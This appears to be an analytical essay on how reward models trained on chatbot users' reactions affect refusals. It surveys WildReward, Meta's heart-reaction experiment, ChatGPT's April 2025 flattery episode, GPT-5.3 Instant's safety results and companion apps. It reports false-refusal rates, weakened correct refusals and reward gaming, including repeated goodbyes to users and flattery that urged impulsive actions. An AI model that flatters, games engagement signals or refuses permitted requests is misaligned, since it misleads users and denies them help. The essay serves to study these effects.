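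### From follow-up messages to a score

Most follow-up messages from users don't comment on the previous reply. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, label each one's attitude toward the previous reply. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages by hand. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, and the rest were follow-up questions on the same subject.

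To build the training data, they used five levels of satisfaction instead of three.

| Level | What the user's message does | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | Criticizes or rejects the reply | 1 |
| Error correction | Points out a mistake or an ignored instruction | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | Shows no clear attitude | none (excluded) |
| Positive engagement | Builds on the reply with obvious interest | 3 |
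| Explicit satisfaction | Expresses thanks or says the problem is solved | 4 |

Because praise was scarce, they also counted a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one from the same user within two turns. This added 12,310 examples and increased the positive group by 29%. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples, each consisting of the conversation so far, the user's request, the reply and a label. These figures imply that roughly 55,000 examples are positive and 131,000 are negative.

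Some of the labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the reply more than the user's reaction. When the user's message was unclear, its instructions allowed it to label a good reply as positive engagement and a wrong or unsafe one as an explicit rejection. An unsafe answer could therefore get the lowest label even if the user hadn't complained, which would push the reward model toward refusals. If this happened often, users' own reactions penalize refusals more than the experiment suggests.

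WildReward learns from these labels by estimating three probabilities for each reply: that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. A label of 2, for example, means yes to the first and no to the other two. During training, the model receives a penalty for each of the three, which grows as the probability it gave to the correct answer shrinks:

penalty = −Σ log(probability given to the correct yes or no), summed over the three thresholds

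Suppose the model gives a reply probabilities of 90%, 20% and 5% of passing the three thresholds. If the label is 2, the model gave the correct answers probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, and the penalty is about 0.4. If the label is 1, the penalty is about 2.6 because the model was badly wrong about the first threshold. Training adjusts the model to make these penalties smaller on average.

The finished model turns the same probabilities into a score between 1 and 4:

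score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

The reply in the example scores 1 + 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.15, which is the model's predicted average label for it. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming during training that they are evenly spaced. But the final score counts each step equally, so moving from a rejection to a correction adds as much as moving from interest to thanks.

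The resulting model is good enough that a developer might want to use it. Peng and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, both beat all eight conventional reward models in the comparison, including two with 70 billion parameters. But on another test, RewardBench, the 4B version came last and the 8B version beat only one of the eight.

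### Correcting complaints about refusals

To deal with users' complaints about correct refusals, the researchers added a step called refusal validation. For each reply that had drawn a rejection or a correction, they used gpt-oss-120b to classify whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They treated complaints about refusals of harmful requests as unjustified. The step corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

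The instructions for this step act as a content policy. They list sexual content among the harmful categories and creative writing among the safe ones, so they don't make clear whether refusing to write an erotic story is correct. Birch's developer would need different instructions from Alder's.

The original logs probably contained more than 572 such complaints, because Peng and colleagues started from the version of WildChat-4.8M that leaves out toxic conversations, where users would have been most likely to meet a correct refusal.

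The researchers' own filters also excluded replies shorter than ten words, which would include a bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Kireyev's figures for one version of GPT-4 suggest that short refusals drive away more users than long ones, so this filter probably removed some of the refusals people liked least. Another filter excluded requests that came after more than 20 turns of conversation, which would affect long role-plays.

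### What happened without the correction

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of each cleaning step by retraining the 4B model without it and testing the result on RM-Bench's middle difficulty level. Each test item has a prompt with a better and a worse reply, and the reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. Guessing would be right half the time. One group of safety items has sensitive prompts, for which the better reply is a refusal, and the other has harmless prompts, for which the better reply is a helpful answer.

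| Version of the 4B model | Chat | Math | Code | Prefers a correct refusal | Prefers a helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cleaning steps | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal validation | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No search for hidden praise | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither step | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

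Without refusal validation, the model did much worse than guessing on sensitive prompts and almost perfectly on harmless ones. Both changes came from scoring refusals low, which made the model tend to prefer answering even when it should have refused. Always preferring the answer would be right on 0% of the sensitive prompts and 100% of the harmless ones, and the uncorrected model had moved most of the way toward that rule.

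Most of the change was a general bias against refusals, by a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that the gap between the refusal's score and the answer's score follows a bell curve of the same width for sensitive and harmless prompts, and that the worse reply to a harmless prompt is a refusal. In the corrected model, the refusal's average lead is then 1.3 standard deviations on sensitive prompts and −0.6 on harmless ones. Without the correction, the leads are −0.6 and −1.9. The lead therefore fell by 1.9 standard deviations on sensitive prompts and by 1.3 on harmless ones. The distance between the two averages also shrank from 1.9 to 1.3, so the model became somewhat worse at telling sensitive prompts from harmless ones.

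Peng and colleagues present refusal validation as an improvement and discuss only the change on sensitive prompts. But the corrected reward model scores a refusal above a helpful answer on 28% of harmless prompts, so a chatbot trained with it might refuse too often.

| Model | Wrong on the 100 sensitive prompts | Wrong on the 900 harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With refusal validation | 10 | 252 | 262 |
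| Without it | 72 | 27 | 99 |

The uncorrected model makes fewer mistakes overall unless more than about 29% of the prompts are sensitive. Its mistakes are worse, though, because helping with a dangerous request can do more harm than refusing a harmless one. A developer could reasonably prefer either model, depending on the requests it expects and how serious they are.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers tested one small model on one benchmark and report a single result for each version, without showing how much results vary between training runs. The search for hidden praise had nothing to do with refusals, yet when it was left out, the share of correct refusals that the model preferred fell by 22 points. When refusal validation was also missing, leaving out the search raised that share by 11 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Even so, both versions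 without refusal validation scored below 40% on sensitive prompts and above 95% on harmless ones, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing.

### Why so few labels mattered

The 572 corrected labels are a tiny part of the dataset but probably a large share of its refusal examples. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that refusals made up fewer than 1% of WildChat replies. At that rate, the 186,000 examples would include at most 1,860 refusals, and the 572 would be at least 30% of them. The remaining examples, which cover coding, essays and recipes, teach the model little about when to refuse.

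The way the labels were collected also hides most of the people who accept a refusal. A user who leaves after a refusal sends no follow-up, so the refusal gets no label. A user who accepts it and asks about something else sends a neutral message, which the researchers exclude. Suppose a chatbot correctly refuses 1,000 requests, with these results:

| Reaction to the refusal | Users | In the training data? |
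|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 400 | No |
| Moves on to another request | 450 | No |
| Objects | 140 | Yes, as negative |
| Thanks the chatbot | 10 | Yes, as positive |

Only 14% of the users objected, but their objections make up 93% of the labels. If objections count as 1 and thanks as 4, the refusals average 1.2. If compliant answers to similar requests average 2, the reward model will learn to prefer compliance. Correcting the 140 negative labels would reverse that preference, and so would deleting them, since only the ten favorable labels would remain. Peng and colleagues don't specify which they did.

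*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with signals such as copying a reply. Users copy a reply only if they like it and are in a situation where people copy things. People often copy a useful fact but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Hardly anyone copies a refusal, so a developer who counted every uncopied reply as a failure would count nearly every refusal as one. The same thing happened to refusals that received no heart in Meta's data.

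Wang and colleagues propose separately estimating how likely a user is to approve of a reply and how likely a user is to react at all. A reply that rarely draws a reaction is then penalized less for being ignored. They tested this on artificial reactions created from existing rating datasets, so the results don't show how well the method would recover real users' opinions of refusals.

Chatbots often refuse in stock phrases, which may add to the problem because a reward model can recognize them more easily than it can judge whether a request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* found that such phrases taught chatbots to rely on superficial cues, and a reward model could learn a similar shortcut. If nearly every reply that opens with an apology has a low label, the model can predict the label without considering the request. A few hundred well-labeled exceptions would make the shortcut unreliable.

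### Why an average error rate is misleading

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, analyze what happens when labels are more often wrong for some replies than for others. They define two error rates for each reply. One, μ, is the chance that a reply deserving approval gets a negative label. The other, ν, is the chance that a reply deserving disapproval gets a positive one. The labels then follow this equation:

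observed approval = (1 − μ − ν) × true approval + ν

Suppose every correct refusal deserves approval, but 80% of them get a negative label and 5% of bad replies get a positive one. The observed approval rate for correct refusals is then 20%. A developer who assumed a uniform label error rate of 0.3% would barely adjust that figure, but one who knew the two error rates for refusals could recover the true approval rate: (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.80 − 0.05) = 100%.

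Working backward is unreliable when the error rates are high. If the developer observed 17% approval instead of 20%, the same calculation would give 80%, turning a three-point error into a twenty-point one. If the two error rates added up to 100%, users would approve of good and bad replies equally often, and no calculation could recover the truth from their reactions.

The error rates also can't generally be learned from the faulty labels alone, so Pan and colleagues use a small set of trustworthy labels, such as those from an expert audit, to estimate how often the labels for each kind of reply are wrong. They then adjust the penalty for every example accordingly. Like refusal validation, their method uses a few careful judgments to correct a large amount of user feedback, but it could also correct errors nobody had thought to look for.

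Calling these complaints errors can be misleading, however. In Pan and colleagues' example, people disagree over whether a practical reply is better than a sympathetic one. A person who wanted an erotic story and objected to a refusal has correctly reported what they wanted. The label is wrong only as a measure of whether the chatbot followed its policy, so the trustworthy labels have to come from somebody who applies that policy. A developer who collected them by asking more users would get a more accurate measure of what users want, but the bias against refusals would remain.

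### Other studies of feedback in public logs

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find user feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. From each collection, they compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones. In both collections, the messages that led to praise scored slightly higher than the others on an automatic toxicity measure. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for granting improper requests. Some of the praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M was meant to encourage the model to go further.

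Complaints lower the scores a reward model gives to refusals, and praise raises the scores it gives to the answers users got instead. Refusal validation corrects only for the complaints, so an answer that should have been a refusal would keep its high label if the user praised it.

Another result in the same study seems to contradict WildReward. About 2.5% of LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of WildChat replies were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether users had complained, praised the reply or done neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that people complain mainly about unsatisfactory answers and that refusals play little part.

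The two studies' findings are consistent on how common these complaints are. The 572 correct refusals make up about 0.4% of WildReward's about 131,000 negative examples, which fits a rate below 1%. Refusals can cause very few of the complaints in a log and still receive mostly negative labels.

The similar rates suggest that refusals did not draw complaints several times as often as other WildChat replies. If they had, refusals should have been clearly overrepresented among the 1,000 complaints. But with fewer than ten refusals in each WildChat group, the study could not have detected a smaller difference, such as refusals being half as common among praised replies. GPT-4o-mini's sorting errors would also blur any difference between the groups, since it correctly distinguished praise, complaints and neutral messages only 55% of the time on a hand-labeled set.

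The *WildFeedback* dataset (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles harmful preferences at a later stage. GPT-4 searched about 149,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and found 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues used these to build 20,281 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. In one version of the dataset, the rejected reply was the one that had caused the complaint, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred reply from a summary of what the user seemed to want.

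A correct refusal that annoyed a user could therefore become the rejected reply in a pair. Shi and colleagues recognized that some users want harmful or explicit material, so they instructed GPT-4 to keep the preferred reply safe and used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. A chatbot trained on such a pair would learn to refuse more politely if GPT-4 wrote a politer refusal, but to refuse less if GPT-4 granted a milder form of the request. The pairs are published, so researchers could count how often each happened.

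Other researchers argue that feedback is not too noisy to use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve replies that users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% after seeing it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

Before running that test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Another language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. A filter like this might also remove some complaints about correct refusals, since one user's wish for erotica doesn't mean the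 chatbot should write it for everyone. That would depend on whether the filtering model classified the complaint as a personal preference or as a chatbot's failure to do its job.

The study also gives a reason to be careful about using AI to check users' feedback. In real conversations where a reply that used the complaint succeeded and one without it failed, an AI judge preferred the successful reply only 34% to 54% of the time. Deciding whether a refusal was justified is a different task, but refusal validation also relies on a single AI model's judgment. If that model classifies too many requests as harmful, it will reject valid complaints about false refusals.

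### Would the chatbot itself refuse less?

A biased reward model affects users only if a developer trains a chatbot with it. Peng and colleagues trained one with WildReward, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but they did not measure how often it refused. The chatbot wrote eight replies to each training prompt, the researchers used WildReward to pick the best and the worst, and training made replies like the best one more likely. Across six tests of math, general knowledge, following instructions and open-ended requests, the average score rose from 58.1 to 62.6, with the largest gains on the open-ended requests.

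None of the six measures safety or false refusals. The researchers also used the corrected reward model, so the results can't show what the biased one would have done. Their 20,000 training prompts came from a general collection of instructions and were 60% subjective tasks, 20% math and 20% common-sense reasoning. Few would have prompted a refusal, so the reward model would have had little opportunity to discourage one.

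A reward model biased against refusals could favor a compliant reply over a refusal only if the chatbot wrote at least one of each for the same request. If the chatbot refuses a request nine times in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight replies complies. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000, the chance is 0.8%. Borderline requests would therefore supply nearly all the pairs that train the chatbot to refuse less.

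Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same chatbot, one with the corrected reward model and one with the uncorrected one, on prompts that include borderline and harmful requests. They could count correct and false refusals before and after training. If training reduced only false refusals in the uncorrected copy, the bias would be fairly harmless.

### Could a few users cause the effect?

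Even if the bias carries over to a chatbot, it may not come from permissiveness-seeking users. The 572 complaints about correct refusals could have come from ordinary users having an unusual conversation, or from a few regulars who each complained dozens of times. Peng and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and found that the one with more users produced better reward models. They report only overall accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether data from more users makes a reward model penalize refusals less.

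WildChat, the source of WildReward's data, includes some unusually active users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that erotic and explicit material remained common in WildChat after its publishers had cleaned it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used WildChat-4.8M without its toxic conversations, and also removed every conversation that mentioned four characters from a particular video game because one prolific user had produced so many. WildReward's published filters do not include such a step or limit how many examples one user can contribute.

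Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving out refusal validation and varying whose feedback goes into training. They would first identify permissiveness-seeking users by what they asked for in each address's early conversations. They would then train only on later conversations, so that no user is classified by the complaints whose effect is being measured. WildChat's full release would be the best source because it still contains the toxic conversations.

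| Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Everyone's feedback | Whether the bias against refusals appears at all |
| Permissiveness-seeking users removed | Whether the bias depends on them |
| The same number of labeled refusals removed from other users | Whether removing any complaints about refusals has the same effect |
| Everyone's feedback, with a limit of five examples per address | Whether the bias depends on people who complain repeatedly |

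Suppose a reward model trained on everyone's feedback prefers correct refusals 30% of the time. If that rises to 85% when the permissiveness-seeking users are excluded, but only to 40% when the same number of refusals is removed from other users' feedback instead, then self-selection causes most of the bias against refusals. If it stays near 30% without the permissiveness-seeking users, ordinary users' annoyance is enough to produce the bias. The researchers would need to train each version several times because the scores varied so much in the original experiment. They should also report results for harmless prompts, since a model that favors every refusal would also score well on correct refusals.

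An address does not always correspond to one person, so some permissiveness-seeking users would end up in the wrong group. This would make the groups more alike and could hide a real difference. OpenAI or another company with account data could run the same comparison with fewer errors.

A much easier check would be to count how many addresses sent the 572 complaints. If 20 addresses sent most of them, a handful of people could have caused the bias, and the full experiment would be worth running. If the complaints came from 500 addresses, heavy users could not be responsible, but researchers would still need to look at what else those people asked for to learn whether they had come for a permissive chatbot.

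## Has user feedback weakened refusals in chatbots people use?

Companies train public chatbots on user feedback, and the results have included warmer, more flattering and more engaging replies. There is much less evidence that feedback has weakened refusals. When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, answers that broke its safety rules became slightly more common, but the increase may be due to chance. After OpenAI set out to reduce refusals that users had complained about, its GPT-5.3 Instant gave disallowed sexual answers almost twice as often as its predecessor on the company's own tests. Because OpenAI chose to reduce refusals, this is weaker evidence that training on feedback weakens them automatically.

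### Meta's heart-reaction experiment

Unlike the WildReward researchers, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on heart reactions and tested it on real users. Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers preferred hearts to other signals partly because hearts were a better sign that people would return. When the share of replies given a heart on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings.

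The researchers trained the reward model on a million replies. Because hearts are rare, they chose the data so that 10% of the replies had one. They tried to reduce the model's bias against valid refusals by filtering the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. Filtering can remove unsafe exchanges but can't add refusals that users loved. The researchers therefore left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward, trained on experts' comparisons of replies to harmful prompts.

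They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. For each training prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored best.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers that broke safety rules | False refusals |
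|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

In the live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, the moderate version about 1,100, and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's gain over the baseline is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the aggressive version.

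Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a reward model trained only to compare replies. Adding 10 to every score would not change how the model ranks replies, but it would shrink the 16% loss to about 2%.

The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. When the researchers read sample replies, they found that the heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, which is a simpler explanation for the growth than permissiveness. More permissive role-play would also please permissiveness-seeking users, but without refusal rates for each kind of use, we can't tell whether it contributed.

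### Did the heart-trained versions refuse less?

A chatbot that had only become less inclined to refuse would break safety rules more often and refuse fewer harmless requests. Compared with the baseline, the moderate version did both, as its rule violations rose by 1.4 percentage points and its false refusals fell by 1.1 points. The aggressive version's violations rose by 1.3 points, but its false refusals fell by only 0.3 points.

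If the hearts caused these changes, tripling their weight should have made the changes larger. The same objection applies to Han and colleagues' explanation that optimizing for hearts leaves less room to optimize for anything else. Safety's share of the total weight fell from 30% in the baseline to 27% in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one, yet the aggressive version was no less safe than the moderate one.

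Chance could explain much of the pattern. The researchers don't report how many prompts they used to measure safety. A gap of 1.4 points could easily be random with 1,000 prompts per version, but probably not with 10,000.

The safety test may also have missed the requests where refusals were most likely to weaken. During training, the safety reward scored replies to deliberately harmful prompts, while the heart reward scored replies to prompts from Meta's ordinary traffic. For a borderline request in that traffic, the chatbot would be rewarded for earning a heart but not for following the safety rules. It could therefore have kept refusing harmful prompts while becoming more willing to write, for example, a risqué scene.

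Training did pass on another of the reward model's biases, a preference for replies containing "bye". In Meta's data, these replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

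A twofold difference in the data thus led to a nearly fourfold change in behavior. False refusals changed far less, even though the reward model was biased against refusals too. The safety reward may have counteracted that bias, or the ordinary prompts may have contained too few refused requests for the bias to matter.

### Using hearts to decide which model to release

The heart-predicting score could affect refusals even if a developer never trained a chatbot on it. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of their chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the reward model's scores for each version. The averages closely tracked the change each version had made in how often users gave hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers suggest using the score to block the release of a new model if it is likely to please users less than the current one.

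Such a gate would tend to block stricter models. Suppose answers score 0.022 on average and refusals 0.002. The current model refuses 1% of prompts and averages 0.0218. A candidate that writes equally good answers but refuses 3% would average 0.0214, about 2% lower, and would fail a gate that allowed no decline, even if every additional refusal was correct.

A developer could still get the stricter model through the gate by making it more cheerful. The moderate version's average score was 18% higher than the baseline's, far more than the 2% lost in the example. So the gate would pressure developers to compensate for strictness in other ways, but it would not rule it out.

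The separate safety check that Han and colleagues recommend would block a model that was too lenient, but it wouldn't bring back a stricter model that the heart gate had rejected. To fix that, the developer could exclude correct refusals from the average or compare models only on prompts that both answered.

The 0.95 correlation may also weaken if a model is trained directly on hearts. None of the ten versions had been, and a model trained to raise the score can learn tricks like the repeated goodbyes.

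### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a clearer case of user feedback making a chatbot worse, but the documented problem was flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model toward flattery, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

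User feedback influenced both the training and the decision to launch, but people at OpenAI chose to add the reward and to launch. They also responded quickly, changing the system prompt on the Sunday after the launch, a day before the rollback began.

OpenAI's two accounts focus on flattery and give no refusal rates. Before the A/B test, the company ran safety tests that it says mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. A large drop in refusals of dangerous requests would probably have shown up in those tests. A smaller drop in refusals of erotic fiction or offensive jokes could more easily have gone unnoticed, as the flattery did.

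OpenAI's primary reward signal had been limiting flattery before it was weakened. If correct refusals also depend on that signal, any new reward that competes with it could weaken those refusals, even if users' ratings contained no complaints about them.

### Fewer refusals in GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday ChatGPT conversations. The company had heard feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely, or sounded preachy about sensitive topics. It said the new model significantly reduced unnecessary refusals.

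For the model's system card, a safety report published with the release, OpenAI tested how often three successive models produced content that its policies disallow. These are the failure rates, calculated from the published scores:

| Test category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Graphic violence | 11.1% | 14.8% | 21.9% |
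| Violent illicit behavior | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Self-harm | 12.6% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 34.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| Hate | 4.1% | 14.9% | 13.2% |

The rise in disallowed sexual content is the best sign in these cases that a released chatbot's correct refusals weakened. The test counts only content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, so the model granting more requests it was supposed to grant can't explain the increase. OpenAI acknowledges the worse results for sexual content and self-harm, but says the worse results for graphic violence and violent illicit behavior have low statistical significance. It also cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

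Training the model to answer more questions about sensitive topics may have made it answer some it should have declined. The uncorrected WildReward model similarly preferred answers over refusals for both harmless and harmful requests. But a general bias against refusals would have raised every failure rate, whereas the rate for nonviolent illicit behavior fell by more than half.

Failure rates also change a lot between versions for other reasons. The failure rate for hate content more than tripled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, even though users complained that GPT-5.2 refused too much. A careful comparison would require two models that differed only in the effort to reduce refusals.

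OpenAI linked the change to users' complaints in its announcement, but the company decided to act on them and to release the model with the worse sexual-content result. The complaints also may not have come from permissiveness-seeking users, since someone with a medical question can be just as annoyed by a lecture as someone who wants an erotic story.

### Companion chatbots trained for engagement

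Companion apps have a more direct commercial reason to train on user behavior, because conversation is the product. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and other personas, was an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models that predicted whether a user would keep talking and whether they would press the button for a different reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

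This method can reduce refusals without changing the chatbot itself. If the reward model always scores an answer above a refusal, the user sees a refusal only when all four replies are refusals. A request that the chatbot refuses 30% of the time would then end in a refusal 0.8% of the time, and one it refuses 90% of the time would end in a refusal 66% of the time. As with training, the effect would be greatest on borderline requests.

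Chai's chatbot probably refused few requests to begin with, because it was an early open model fine-tuned on novels. Irvine and colleagues compared groups of new users over 30 days and calculated how much each reward model improved engagement over the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
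| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward based on requests for a different reply raised retention twice as much as the one based on continued conversation. It would probably also penalize refusals more consistently, because a person who presses the button for another reply has clearly rejected the refusal, while one who argues or repeats the request, as many of the GPT-3.5 users in Kireyev's study did, keeps the conversation going. A company that chose its reward by retention would therefore have reason to pick a signal that penalizes refusals.

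Meta has published a much more detailed account of a companion product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

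False refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. In conversations with Meta's own testers, they fell by about a quarter, to around 20%, after peaking above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions. The researchers present those peaks as excessive caution that later versions corrected.

Paid annotators, whose judgments provided the main reward, contributed more to reducing refusals than users' reactions did. Meta considered false refusals a defect and set out to remove them. It consistently asked annotators whether each reply was a false refusal and used a language model to measure the rate for every version. User behavior influenced which versions did well in the A/B tests, but those tests can't show how much of an engagement gain came from fewer refusals.

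Nie and colleagues report the rate of false refusals but not the rate of correct ones. The bell-curve model used earlier for WildReward shows why both are necessary. Suppose the chatbot originally declined 95% of the requests it should decline. If it had simply become more willing to answer everything, the published drop in false refusals from 20% to 5% would have come with a drop in correct refusals from 95% to about 80%. If it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, correct refusals could have stayed at 95% with the same drop in false refusals.

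### xAI's choices about sexual content

At xAI, the reported changes came mostly from management. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in early 2026, relied on documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous. Two people told the reporters that Elon Musk, the company's founder, promoted the metric "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. As part of the push for popularity, the company loosened its limits on sexual material and released sexualized companion characters.

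xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. Two people said that rule had changed by summer 2025. One employee said a team working on Grok's audio abilities regularly trained the chatbot on sexually explicit conversations.

Users' conversations could make Grok more sexual, but only after managers removed a barrier that had kept sexual material out of training. The companion characters didn't need such training, because xAI wrote sexual behavior into their instructions. Siddiqui and colleagues don't describe a reward model trained on users' ratings.

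A usage target can have much the same effect as a biased reward model. If refusals shorten conversations, a manager judged on user seconds has a reason to relax them. But Musk had marketed Grok as an edgy alternative to its rivals from the start, so the company might have loosened the limits even without the target. Neither explanation depends on permissiveness-seeking users dominating the logs.

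### How developers limit the influence of feedback

Developers who use feedback have described several ways to limit its side effects, though most were designed with flattery or poor writing in mind. The strongest limit is to keep predicted user reactions out of reinforcement learning. After experimenting with them, Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct reward for several reasons:

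- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which rewards thanks and goodbyes.
- They often skip rating a useful clarifying question and rate the final answer instead.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with the kind of conversation, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the reply.
- The mood of earlier messages influences the score for the latest one.

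The third problem could affect refusals in romantic role-play. If users rate such scenes highly, a reward model may give high scores to any response that resembles one. A refusal interrupts the scene, so it could score lower even when it is correct.

Meta uses predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation to help rank candidate replies for its training examples. It also limits how far a new model can move toward what the main reward model prefers. In one failed version, the reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but active users engaged 2.9% less. Meta now aims for a preference rate of about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. The limit also reduces the damage from unnoticed biases, including any bias against refusals.

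Meta also removes unsafe conversations before using user traffic for training, so complaints about refusals of clearly harmful requests should rarely reach the reward models, though borderline conversations could still pass the filter. The company removes near-duplicate prompts and caps each character at 3% of the data, which would limit the most prolific story writers. Its published limits don't include a cap per user.

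Some sampling methods can accidentally increase role-play's influence. Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by picking those whose replies had low average scores, but the sample contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. This happened because longer conversations received lower scores, whatever the quality of the reply. They switched to prompts whose candidate replies received widely varying scores.

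After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. This could protect refusals if the company measures them and is willing to stop a release when they decline. Measurement alone isn't enough, since OpenAI reported GPT-5.3 Instant's worse sexual-content result and released the model anyway.

OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may reduce flattery, which people can enjoy at first and later tire of. It would do less to protect correct refusals, because a person who wants erotic fiction and never gets it may be just as dissatisfied a month later. The 4,000 people who left Alder would lower a long-term measure more than they would lower the thumbs ratings, since they had stopped rating anything.

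Meta's separate safety reward addresses refusals directly, and the rate of rule-breaking answers rose by no more than 1.4 points in the heart experiment. But Meta adds its rewards together, so popularity can make up for a low safety score, a weakness that OpenAI's multiplied safe-completion score avoids. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter design for the goodbye problem, in which a reply would earn credit for hearts only if it also scored well for helpfulness. A developer could apply the same kind of condition to safety, so that a correct refusal could still gain points for warmth but an answer that broke the policy would gain none for popularity.

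## Can the process feed itself over repeated retraining?

In theory, the process can feed itself. If weaker refusals attract more people who dislike refusals, each round of retraining starts from more lopsided feedback than the last. The drift would usually level off where the developer's corrections balance the pressure from users. It would keep growing only if self-selection and training on feedback together outweighed those corrections. Experiments with simulated users show that errors in feedback can compound over many rounds, but they kept the mix of users fixed. Nobody appears to have measured the full cycle in a deployed chatbot.

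### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on defaults it helped cause. A chatbot's refusals similarly influence who uses it and what they complain about.

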